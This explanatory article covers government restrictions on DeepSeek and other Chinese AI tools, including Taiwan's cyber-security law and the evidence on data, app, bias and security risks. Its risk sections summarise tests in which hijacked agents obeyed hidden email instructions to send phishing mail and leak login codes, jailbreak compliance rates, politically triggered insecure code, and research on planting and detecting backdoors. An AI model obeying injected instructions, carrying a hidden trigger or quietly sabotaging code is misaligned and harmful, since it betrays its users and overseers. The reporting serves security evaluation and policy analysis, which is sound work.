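# Tiered restrictions on foreign AI tools in government and critical infrastructure

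## What are tiered restrictions on foreign AI tools?

A tiered restriction on a foreign AI tool is a rule whose strictness depends on who uses the tool, or for what. Typically, a government bans the tool in its own offices, bans it or sets conditions on its use at companies that run power plants and telephone networks, and does not restrict private individuals. A foreign AI tool here means an AI model, app or service whose developer or operator is under another country's jurisdiction. In most of the rules now in force, that country is China. DeepSeek, a chatbot and family of AI models, prompted most of these rules. Its developer, a Hangzhou company also called DeepSeek, is owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer.

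Governments began to write these rules in late January 2025. Italy, Taiwan, Australia, South Korea and three US states acted within about three weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model. The Czech government barred DeepSeek's products from its state administration in July 2025. Individual US federal agencies made their own rules until 2026. The Department of Homeland Security published a notice of a ban for federal agencies on 19 October 2026. The order behind it dates from late July, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the order does not cover private computers or personal use.

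### Whom the rules bind

Restrictions on foreign AI tools usually have four tiers, ordered by the legal power they require: government devices and networks, suppliers to government, operators of critical infrastructure, and the general public. Governments tend to start with themselves because they need the least legal power there. As an employer, a government can block a website on its own computers without asking parliament, and as a customer, it can write conditions into its contracts. It usually needs a statute to instruct a private hospital or electricity company. Banning an app for the whole population requires a stronger statute and a reason that will survive in court.

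Restrictions on government devices depend on the equipment as well as the person using it. *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, summarises Virginia's order of February 2025. The order covers agency employees on state-issued devices, contractors on equipment the state owns or leases, and anyone who connects through a state wireless network. A visitor who opens DeepSeek on a private phone over a state office's wifi therefore breaks the rule. Texas goes further and covers employees' own phones if they use them for work, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* (2025).

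Suppliers are also a concern, because a ministry can ban a chatbot for its own staff and then hire a translation agency that puts the ministry's letters through it. The Texas rule covers contractors for this or a similar reason. Inside Global Tech warned in February 2025 that a federal ban could extend to all federal contractors, possibly without the usual exemptions for off-the-shelf goods and very small purchases.

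Critical infrastructure means services whose failure would harm a whole society, such as power, water, telecoms, health and finance. Each country's law has its own list. Governments often restrict AI tools in these services through the regulators that already oversee the companies. In Taiwan, the authority in charge of each industry must ensure that infrastructure providers comply, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*. Some operators act without waiting for an instruction. The state-run Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power blocked AI services including DeepSeek at the start of February 2025, according to Reuters' *South Korean ministries block DeepSeek on security concerns, officials say* (2025).

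That company is both a state enterprise and an infrastructure operator, and the levels overlap like this in many places. Taiwan puts state-owned enterprises, public schools, and public venues that the state runs or contracts out on the same level as government agencies. The purpose of use can matter too. Taiwan's cabinet spokeswoman said public universities and research institutions could use DeepSeek with approval, the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

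There is usually no rule for the general public, though Italy is the main exception. When South Korean ministries began to block DeepSeek, The Korea Times' *Gov't ministries block access to DeepSeek due to security concerns* (2025) had the subheading "Personal use still permitted". In Taiwan, some legislators warned private firms and citizens, but no prohibition applied to them.

### Three ways to use the same model

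"Using DeepSeek" can mean at least three different things, and the user's data ends up in a different place with each.

The DeepSeek phone app is a hosted service, meaning the model runs on the provider's own servers. If a clerk pastes a foreign-language letter into the app for translation, the letter is sent to those servers. The company stores the data it collects in China, according to its privacy policy, which is quoted in GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*. US Defense Department employees also used DeepSeek on their work computers, which connected to Chinese servers for at least two days before the Pentagon cut off access, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Staff Used DeepSeek’s Chatbot for Days Before Block* (2025). Users have no practical control over text once they have sent it. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, explained the Taiwanese ban by saying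 that DeepSeek's parent company controls both the storage of the data and what happens to it afterwards.

A university laboratory could instead download R1 and run it on its own computer. R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that DeepSeek publishes the trained parameters (the numbers that training produces) and anyone may copy them. The laboratory could then translate the same letter offline, without sending anything to Hangzhou. Taiwan's science minister, Wu Cheng-wen, advised universities to work this way, though on computers that hold no personal data, according to the Taipei Times.

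Downloading the model does not change its learned behaviour. People who run R1 on their own machines still sometimes get answers that follow the Chinese government's line on subjects such as Taiwan. It is also common for a cloud company outside China to load the downloaded parameters onto its own servers and rent out access. The clerk's letter then goes to the cloud company, not to DeepSeek.

The hardest case is a derived product, which is built on, fine-tuned from or trained with the outputs of another developer's model. For example, a town library might buy a help-desk chatbot from a local software firm that has fine-tuned DeepSeek's published model on common library questions. Readers' questions would then go to the firm, or to whoever rents it servers. But the firm could instead have built a chatbot that passes every question to DeepSeek's paid interface for developers, which would send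 the questions to China. A librarian could not tell the two chatbots apart by looking at the screen.

A product can have an even weaker link to a foreign model through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The new model picks up the old one's abilities but contains none of its parameters. *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies* (Gonzalez, 2026) noted that American firms have long accused Chinese rivals of distilling their models, and nothing prevents American firms from doing the same to Chinese models. A product distilled from DeepSeek sends no data to DeepSeek and contains none of its files. A rule meant only to control where data goes would therefore have no reason to cover the product, but a rule concerned with what the model has learned might. The US federal order covers third-party services developed using DeepSeek, Udinmwen reported,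 while the Taiwanese ban, according to Tang, applies specifically to the web and app versions.

### January and February 2025

DeepSeek released its app on 10 January 2025 and the R1 model on 20 January. The company claimed that R1 performed as well as the best American models. In December 2024 it had announced that training an earlier model, V3, took just under $6 million of computing power. Some in the industry doubted these claims. By 27 January the app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost about 17 per cent of its market value that day, or some $600 billion.

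So officials were dealing with a tool that their own staff had already installed. The first restrictions came quickly, and most of the American dates below come from Inside Global Tech:

- **24 January:** The US Navy emails sailors not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity".
- **28 January:** The Pentagon's network agency begins to block DeepSeek.
- **30 January:** Italy's data protection authority orders DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy.
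- **About 30 January:** The US House of Representatives tells staff not to install DeepSeek on House devices.
- **31 January:** NASA bars DeepSeek from its devices, networks and data.
- **31 January:** Texas becomes the first US state to ban DeepSeek on state devices.
- **31 January:** Taiwan's digital ministry tells agencies and critical infrastructure operators not to use DeepSeek.
- **3 February:** Taiwan's premier announces a ban for all government agencies.
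- **4 February:** Australia orders DeepSeek off federal government systems and devices.
- **4 February:** South Korea's government urges ministries to be careful with AI services, ChatGPT included.
- **5–6 February:** South Korea's industry and defence ministries confirm that they have blocked DeepSeek.
- **10 February:** New York bans DeepSeek on state devices and networks.
- **11 February:** Virginia does the same, and includes contractors who use state equipment.
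- **15 February:** South Korea's data protection regulator suspends new downloads of the app.

The Navy may not belong at the head of this list, because its email was not a new ban on a Chinese product. Its spokesman told Stars and Stripes (2025), a newspaper for the US armed forces, that the email only reminded sailors of a standing rule against all publicly accessible, open-source AI programs, and that DeepSeek was the latest example. The email did, however, mention concerns about the model's "origin and usage". Press reports also differ on the date of the Italian block. *South Korea’s government is the latest to block China’s DeepSeek* (Lim, 2025) gives 28 January, the day the regulator sent DeepSeek its questions, but the order itself is dated 30 January.

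Officials could act this quickly because few of them needed a new law. Taiwan applied principles its cabinet had issued in 2019 on products that endanger national cyber security. The Navy had a memo from September 2023, Italy had European data protection law, and Texas already kept a list of prohibited technologies. Officials who wanted a new statute moved much more slowly. On 7 February two members of Congress introduced a bill to keep DeepSeek off federal devices, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed state versions. None of these bills had become law when Virginia's governor signed his order.

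### Kaspersky, Huawei and TikTok

Governments had imposed similar restrictions on foreign technology before DeepSeek. In 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to find and remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. Australia issued a similar direction on Kaspersky on 21 February 2025, seventeen days after its DeepSeek direction and under the same security framework, according to the Australian Government's *Protective Security Directions under PSPF*. The United States restricted the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei through purchasing rules, which forbid agencies to buy its equipment and, with some exceptions, to contract with companies that use it. The model for restrictions on official phones was the bans on TikTok, the video app whose parent company is Chinese. Texas and Taiwan banned it from government devices in 2022, and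 the European Commission and NATO did so in early 2023. In 2025 Texas added DeepSeek to its existing list of banned apps, alongside several share-trading apps and the social network RedNote.

The comparison with Kaspersky fits the DeepSeek app well but the DeepSeek model poorly. DeepSeek's licence for R1 lets anyone alter the model and sell it under another name, which nobody could lawfully do with Kaspersky's program.

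### Device bans, procurement exclusions and nationwide blocks

Headlines call all of these measures "bans", but they place duties on different people.

A device ban, such as the House of Representatives' notice, is an instruction to staff and to the technicians who manage their computers. It is cheap and quick, and an IT department can enforce much of it with a filter, but employees may still use DeepSeek on their home computers. What it covers at work depends on its wording. The Navy's email told sailors not to download, install or use the model, which would include a copy on a disconnected laptop, whereas a ban on the app alone would not cover that copy.

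A procurement exclusion applies to officials who sign contracts and companies that seek them. It can cover the library's chatbot, which a device ban would probably miss because librarians don't open DeepSeek itself. However, someone has to find out what is inside the products on offer. The US federal order of 2026 is an exclusion and removal order, which combines the two approaches by barring the supplier from procurement and requiring agencies to remove its products from the systems they already run.

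A nationwide block requires the developer, app stores or internet providers to cut off access, so it affects everyone in the country. India imposed one in 2020 on TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. South Korea's suspension of downloads was milder because it kept out new users but let existing users keep the app. As GZERO Media pointed out, people can get around even a full block by using a virtual private network to disguise their location.

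Italy's measure is legally narrower than the nationwide block it is usually called. *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2025), an order from the Italian data protection authority, requires two DeepSeek companies to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through the DeepSeek service. By the day of the order, DeepSeek had already withdrawn its app from the Italian app stores, but the website still worked for people who had registered earlier. The order did not affect copies of DeepSeek's R1 model running on people's own computers in Italy, because those copies sent no data to either company.

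## What risks do governments cite, and how good is the evidence?

Governments that restrict DeepSeek mostly give the same reasons. The company stores what users type on servers in China, where the state can demand it. Its phone app has poor security. Its models repeat official Chinese positions, and hostile people can easily misuse them. The US federal order of 2026 adds that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). Security researchers also worry that the models write unsafe code and that a developer could plant hidden behaviour in a model's weights (its trained parameters).

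Some of these risks come from the hosting or the phone app, so a user can avoid them and still use the model. Others come from the model's weights and remain even when the user runs a local copy.

| Risk | Where it arises | Does running the weights locally remove it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state access to user data | Hosting | Yes | Storage in China is certain; state access is an inference from law |
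| Insecure phone app | App | Yes | Demonstrated for early 2025 versions |
| Biased or censored answers | Mainly weights | No | Demonstrated |
| Misuse and hijacking | Weights, though a host can add filters | No | Demonstrated, but varies widely between models |
| Unsafe code after political trigger words | Weights | No | One study, mainly of one model |
| Behaviour planted on purpose | Weights | No | Possible; researchers have built examples |

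### Data stored in China

DeepSeek stores its foreign users' data in China, so a state agency would only have to ask for it, and several Chinese laws give agencies grounds to do so. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 obliges them to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 requires network operators to give the same agencies technical support.

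Lawyers disagree about how far Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law reaches. It contains the qualification "in accordance with law", and some read it as a general declaration rather than a power to demand a particular file. But a company in Hangzhou would struggle to win in court with this narrower reading, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and do little to restrain the security services.

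None of this shows that an agency has ever asked DeepSeek for a user's chats. Any such request would probably be secret, so the lack of public cases proves little either way. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says that Americans' data passes through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated as a Chinese military company. That would make interception easier, but it doesn't show that anyone reads the traffic.

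The best-documented exposure of DeepSeek chats resulted from carelessness, and foreign spies could have read the chats without relying on Chinese law. In January 2025, the company left a database unsecured, and the cloud security team Wiz Research discovered it, according to VentureBeat. 9to5Mac reported that the database held more than a million lines of log entries, including chat histories and secret keys.

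There seems to be no public report of government secrets leaking through DeepSeek. The US Department of Homeland Security acknowledged that it had received no report of sensitive US government information leaking, according to *去中化＋1！美將中國DeepSeek踢出政府IT網 應用產品一起被禁* (楊, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk that drew on the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo. But Pentagon staff used the chatbot on work computers in January 2025, so DeepSeek has almost certainly received some text from government machines.

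The case for restriction on this ground is therefore precautionary. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the select committee, defends that approach by pointing to Huawei. Congressional investigators warned about Huawei's equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison supports acting early, but it doesn't show how likely it is that the Chinese government reads DeepSeek's logs.

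### The phone apps

The most detailed study of the app came from the mobile security company NowSecure (2025), which ran the iPhone version on real devices and monitored what it sent. NowSecure published its results on 6 February 2025 and urged companies and agencies to remove the app.

The DeepSeek iPhone app sent some registration and device data over the internet without encryption. It had disabled App Transport Security, the iPhone's built-in protection against this, for all its connections. Anyone watching the connection could read the data, and anyone controlling the network could also change it on the way. NowSecure pointed out that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that broke into American internet providers in 2024, had that kind of access.

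The app encrypted some of its data, but badly. It used Triple DES, an old cipher with known weaknesses, and the key was in the app's code, so everyone who downloads the app has it. The researchers also recovered a username, a password and encryption keys from a cache file on the phone, although an attacker would normally need the unlocked phone to get them.

A further problem is fingerprinting, which means combining small details about a device until they identify its owner. The DeepSeek app, for example, collected the phone's name, which on many iPhones includes the owner's name. NowSecure gave the example of two people who ask DeepSeek the same question about nanoparticles. One looks like a student. The other has the newest iPad and connects through FirstNet, the American network for emergency services, and so looks like a target for espionage. NowSecure called the example contrived, but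 it shows why an agency might worry about harmless questions.

These flaws have been demonstrated, but the evidence has limits. The unencrypted requests that NowSecure described carried details such as the phone's language and operating system, not the text of chats. NowSecure sells app testing, and it called DeepSeek "high profile, but not unique". Its results describe the app in early 2025, and a developer can fix flaws of this sort in an update. Bot Mutiny reported that the US order of July 2026 still cites those results.

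Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security tested the iPhone and Android apps at about the same time and drew a more cautious conclusion. Both versions connected to servers in China belonging to Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, and to cloud platforms run by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. The traffic was encrypted, so the institute could not tell what the apps were sending. Its vice president, Kung Hua-chung, thought the data was probably for marketing, the Taipei Times reported. The digital minister, Huang Yen-nun, said there was not enough evidence of a breach of the personal data law to extend the ban to private companies.

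A server's location can also be misleading. NowSecure traced one ByteDance service to a US internet address registered to Level 3, an American telecoms company. A network administrator who blocked only Chinese addresses would have let that traffic through.

In November 2025 Taiwan's National Security Bureau, an intelligence agency, warned the public about five Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek. It objected to the amount of personal data the apps collected and to the slant of their answers. It also said the models could write attack scripts that made "security management" harder (The Hacker News, 2025). The last complaint is a weak argument against Chinese chatbots in particular, since most models that write good code can write such scripts under some circumstances.

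### Biased and censored answers

A model that follows the Chinese government's line could distort a briefing without anyone noticing. An official who asked for a summary of a territorial dispute, for instance, might get Beijing's account presented as neutral background. Chinese rules encourage this. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, explains that China's interim measures on generative AI require services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity.

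The main test of bias comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that evaluates AI models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives. CAISI used 190 open-ended questions in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

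*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 model gave misleading Chinese Communist Party lines in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. These rates are low enough that calling the gap fourfold can make it sound larger than it is. The questions were on sensitive subjects, so a clerk translating a letter about drainage would probably never meet the problem.

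CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A ministry in Canberra that tests the model only in English may therefore miss the censorship that a ministry in Taipei would encounter when using it in Chinese.

Like CAISI, CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, and it saw how the censorship worked in one case. DeepSeek's R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. When CrowdStrike asked it for software for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, the reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the program, but the answer was a one-line refusal. This happened in 45 per cent of cases. There was no filter around the model, so the refusal must have come from the weights.

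An organisation with the skill to retrain a model can reduce its bias. *Hawkish AI?*, a study of DeepSeek's foreign policy biases by the Washington think tank CSIS, recommended that experts continuously test and fine-tune any language model used in national security work, whoever made it.

### Misuse and hijacking

The term "security" often covers two different weaknesses. In a jailbreak, a user tricks a model into helping with something harmful that it would otherwise refuse. In hijacking, an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, reads a message containing hidden instructions from a stranger and obeys them instead of its user. Hijacking is more serious for a ministry because it lets an outsider act through the ministry's own accounts.

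In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI judged DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. In one scenario Ticong described, R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 4 per cent for the American models.

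In CAISI's tests with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, while the American reference models complied with 8 per cent. Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security ran a similar test with 500 jailbreak prompts it had written. Kung said DeepSeek was especially prone to three types of attack and was less secure than other models, above all when an organisation ran it on its own premises. He gave the press no success rates, so his result is hard to compare with CAISI's.

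CAISI has an interest in the result. It ran the evaluation to carry out the White House's AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the announcement to say that "American AI dominates". Still, ordinary test bias can't explain a gap this wide. A better objection is that the evaluation compared models from different generations. R1 came out in January 2025, and GPT-5, one of the American models, came out that August.

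That objection is stronger now because newer Chinese models vary. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost but not security, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek had fixed the problem. Two months later, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese company, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) is the fullest recent evidence, and its results differ from the 2025 findings.

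CAISI tested GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking by hiding hostile instructions in the email, calendar and documents of a simulated workspace. It tried 31 publicly known attacks across four malicious tasks, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system that repeatedly generated new attacks tailored to the model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models tested, but less well than the American closed models. CAISI called it only "potentially more robust" than other Chinese open-weight models, and the adaptive test covered a single task.

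The results on misuse were also mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused to help build an attack on software when the request did not sound malicious, and it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did.

In these comparisons, CAISI tested the American models with the filters their companies add, and the Chinese models without any extra filters, as someone who downloaded them would run them. The results fairly reflect what each user would get, but they are weaker evidence about which weights are safer. A ministry that ran a Chinese model behind good filters of its own might get better results than CAISI's numbers suggest.

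Jailbreaks also matter less once someone has the weights, because anyone with a copy can remove the model's refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee put the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing. But the people who would do this are criminals and hostile states, who can run the model whether or not a ministry uses it. In late September and early October 2026, several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions suffered breaches. The committee, citing public reports, said the attacker used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Restricting the software that South Korean officials may install would not have prevented those breaches.

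Evidence about how well Chinese models can hack may justify better defences for banks and hospitals, but it is also a poor reason to remove those models from clerks' computers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, measured how well the model could build working attacks from known software flaws. NIST has since added a page on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, and the House committee reported that NIST had identified Zhipu's model as the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far.

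### Unsafe code

CrowdStrike suspected that politics might affect R1's nonpolitical work. It asked R1 to write short programs and changed only the description of the customer. For example, it might request code for a financial institution in one prompt, and in another the same code for a financial institution based in Tibet.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security. They tested each task with 120 different descriptions and once with no added description, and sent every version five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI model scored every program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human checked 85 of the scores, and the AI judge identified vulnerable code correctly 91 per cent of the time.

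Without any trigger words, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases, which CrowdStrike considered a good result. The figure rose to 27.2 per cent when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of the Uyghurs and Falun Gong also made the code significantly less secure. In a follow-up, R1 built a complete website for a Uyghur community group that did not check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Its website for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

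CrowdStrike described the rise as almost 50 per cent, which is correct as a proportion but sounds larger than the absolute difference. Of the 250 responses to the Tibet description, 68 were vulnerable programs, where about 48 would be normal. With 121 descriptions, one or two might show a gap like that by luck. But luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the words that stood out were the ones a Chinese censor would pick.

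CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write bad code for these groups. It suggested that R1 had learned negative associations with them during its political training, and that these associations also affected the code it wrote. AI researchers have seen similar effects elsewhere and call them emergent misalignment.

CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, using Meta's Llama, an American model, as the base. The smaller model showed the same biases, often more strongly. So distillation can pass on biases as well as abilities, though the evidence comes from one company's study of one family of models from early 2025.

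### Behaviour planted in the weights

The worry about hidden behaviour goes further than CrowdStrike's finding. A developer could train a model to act normally until it met a particular trigger, and then to do harm. For example, a coding assistant could write sound programs for everyone except one country's defence ministry. Security researchers call this a backdoor. Ordinary malware is a program that could hide in a badly designed model file and run when someone opened it. Software can scan for such malware, and modern file formats for weights hold only numbers, but a backdoor is part of those numbers.

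Researchers have deliberately built models with backdoors. In 2024 a team led by Anthropic, an American AI company, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 doctored documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple trigger that made a model produce gibberish. The number was nearly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. An outsider who gets text into the training data might therefore plant a backdoor without the developer's knowledge, in an American model as well as a Chinese one.

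Backdoor detection is improving. In early 2026 Microsoft researchers published a scanner for open-weight models. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the trigger, so a tester can sometimes get a model to reveal it. The scanner needs the model's weights, so nobody outside OpenAI can use it on ChatGPT. But Microsoft tried it on models much smaller than R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and it works best on simple triggers that always produce the same output. A clean scan would be mildly reassuring but would not rule out a subtler backdoor.

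The public evidence against DeepSeek on this point is thin. CrowdStrike's result comes closest, but CrowdStrike thought sabotage unlikely. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded more generally that the behaviour of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". That is equally true of other models, so the argument for treating Chinese ones differently has to rest on a judgement about their developers and what the Chinese government might ask of those developers.

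### Do American services have the same weaknesses?

Critics of these bans reply that many of the faults are not specific to Chinese tools, which is a good point about several of them. In March 2023, a bug in OpenAI's ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. NowSecure noted that many apps gather device data much as DeepSeek's does. In a test by the American network company Cisco, mentioned by VentureBeat, every jailbreak attempt on DeepSeek succeeded, but most of the same prompts also worked on several American models of the time.

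Non-Chinese AI tools can be biased too. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares CrowdStrike's results with the behaviour of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

Governments outside the United States also face a legal risk from American AI tools. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data in their control in response to a valid legal demand, even if the data is stored abroad. An Italian or Taiwanese official who switches from DeepSeek to ChatGPT therefore still sends text to a company subject to a foreign government's laws. The practical differences are that an American company can challenge a demand in an independent court, and that Italy and Taiwan have friendly relations with the United States.

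CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), from another Washington think tank, accepts part of the criticism, granting that some of the risks belong to any capable AI system without adequate safeguards. It argues that the largest risks come from China's party-state, which tolerates no independent centres of power and treats AI as a tool of government. This is a reasonable answer on data access and planted behaviour, where the danger depends on what someone might choose to do. It is weaker on hijacking, because an agent that obeys instructions in a stranger's email is dangerous in any ministry, whether or not the stranger is Chinese.

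## How does Taiwan restrict Chinese AI tools?

Taiwan bars all Chinese technology from its government offices, including DeepSeek, drones, security cameras and 3D printers. The cabinet introduced the ban as an instruction in 2019, and it became part of the Cyber Security Management Act in December 2025. The ban binds government agencies directly. How far it applies to companies that run critical infrastructure depends on the ministry that oversees their industry. Other companies and private individuals may use DeepSeek freely.

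### The 2019 principles

On 18 April 2019, Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan, issued principles restricting the use of products that endanger national cyber security. The current text, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *各機關對危害國家資通安全產品限制使用原則* (2019), forbids public bodies to buy or use such products unless they have a business need and no alternative. It applies to central and local agencies, public schools, state-owned enterprises and administrative corporations (public bodies that run services such as theatres at arm's length from a ministry).

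The cabinet at first planned to list the banned brands. Agencies had three months to report what they had already bought from dangerous regions, and the cabinet would then compile the list, according to 黃 (2019), *政院公布危害資通安全產品使用原則，3 個月內將公布禁用產品清單*, on the technology news site iThome.

In December 2020 the cabinet adopted a simpler and broader rule. Its secretary-general told agencies by letter to find and replace all Chinese-brand hardware, software and services, and to repeat the inventory every year. The government's procurement commission also wrote the ban into its model contracts, so suppliers that sign them must follow it too, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' report to parliament, *面對歐美各國陸續頒布禁止使用或限制採購大陸資通訊及科技產品* (2022).

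An amendment in November 2022 extended the rules to public venues that agencies run or contract out. That August, hackers had put insults about Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, on a railway station screen during her visit to Taiwan. The ministry told parliament that it wanted to stop hacked equipment in such places from spreading false messages.

The principles were much weaker on critical infrastructure. Each ministry was to supervise the infrastructure providers and government-funded foundations in its field so that they would "refer to" the principles. This was far short of a ban, and a private bank or electricity company could reasonably have treated it as advice.

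### The notice on DeepSeek

The digital ministry applied these rules to DeepSeek on 31 January 2025. It classed DeepSeek as a product that endangers national cyber security because DeepSeek is Chinese and people were increasingly worried about data crossing borders and leaking. The ministry didn't need to test the app first, and the National Institute of Cyber Security tested it in February, after the ban had begun.

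In the same notice, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reminded officials of the cabinet's guidelines on generative AI, which apply to every chatbot, including non-Chinese ones such as ChatGPT. Officials may not give a chatbot confidential information, personal data or anything the government has not cleared for publication.

The notice was less clear about how strictly agencies and companies had to comply. It began as a warning "advising" them to restrict DeepSeek, and three days later the premier announced a ban for all government agencies. The notice also instructed ministries to make sure infrastructure providers followed the restrictions, although the principles only called for providers to refer to them. The Taipei Times reported that the ministry did not explain how it would enforce the ban.

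### Should the law name China?

The ministry was already trying to turn the principles into a statute. In September 2023 it published a draft amendment to bar agencies from using risky products. The draft did not mention China.

Lee Chung-hsien, a professor of electronics engineering at National Cheng Kung University, objected on Facebook that a government cannot set priorities or assign resources without naming the main threat, and that vague terms might confuse the officials who had to apply them. He thought fears of Chinese retaliation were overblown, because the law would protect only government offices and key infrastructure. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, replied through an intermediary. According to the Taipei Times, one of Tang's first acts in office had been to forbid officials to use any technology under Beijing's control, whatever country of origin the product listed.

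A clerk can apply a rule against Chinese products more easily than a rule against dangerous ones. But a product's label doesn't reliably show who controls it, since a Chinese company can set up a subsidiary in Singapore.

Parliament passed the neutrally worded amendment on 29 August 2025. The president promulgated it on 24 September, and the cabinet brought it into force on 1 December. Article 3 of the amended Act, *資通安全管理法* (2025), defines a dangerous product as an information or communications system, service or product that the digital ministry has found to put national cyber security at risk, directly or indirectly. The risk must also affect government operations or social stability.

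According to the government's explanatory notes in *資通安全管理法修正條文對照表*, a table comparing the old and new articles, dangerous products include those from suppliers under the effective control of foreign countries, mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau or hostile forces abroad. Kuo and Liu (2025), in *Amended cyber security law tightens supervision, raises breach fines*, reported that the amendment defines dangerous products as those supplied by "enemy forces" or groups they control, but that idea comes from the notes, not the article. Read literally, the notes would also cover a supplier that the US government controls, though the ministry is unlikely to use them that way.

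The neutral definition lets the ministry restrict a Russian program, or an AI app from a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary, without asking parliament to change the law. Lee still got much of what he wanted, because the implementing rules name China.

### How the ministry reviews a product

The Ministry of Digital Affairs issued those rules, *危害國家資通安全產品審查辦法* (2025), on 19 December 2025 and backdated them to 1 December. A review begins when an agency suspects that a product it uses endangers national cybersecurity. The agency's parent body usually files the report. For example, the transport ministry would report an AI tool that worried the Freeway Bureau. For an infrastructure company, the ministry that oversees its industry files the report.

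If a product is a "mainland brand", the digital ministry can skip the risk assessment and alert other agencies immediately. Under the official notes in *危害國家資通安全產品審查辦法總說明*, a mainland brand is one whose company is registered under mainland Chinese law, wherever its factory is. The definition includes Chinese companies that pose as foreign ones but excludes Taiwanese or American products with Chinese-made parts. In February 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs stated in *資通安全管理法常見問題* (2026), its answers to common questions about the Act, that companies registered in Hong Kong and Macau also count.

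DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company, so the fast route applies to it. The fast route might not apply to the Singapore subsidiary, unless the ministry decided that the subsidiary was really a Chinese company.

For every other product, the ministry has to assess the risk. It looks at the effect on national interests, government operations and social stability, and examines the product's list of components or software. It can also consult outside experts or call a meeting. It must invite the National Security Council, the National Security Bureau, the interior, justice and economic ministries, and the Mainland Affairs Council, which handles relations with China. A review normally takes 30 working days, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' reporting form, *疑似危害國家資通安全產品情資提報表* (2026).

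The form covers the company's nationality, where the product stores personal data, and any tests of where its network traffic goes. It is only for products that agencies already use, so an agency can't use it to check an unfamiliar chatbot before buying it.

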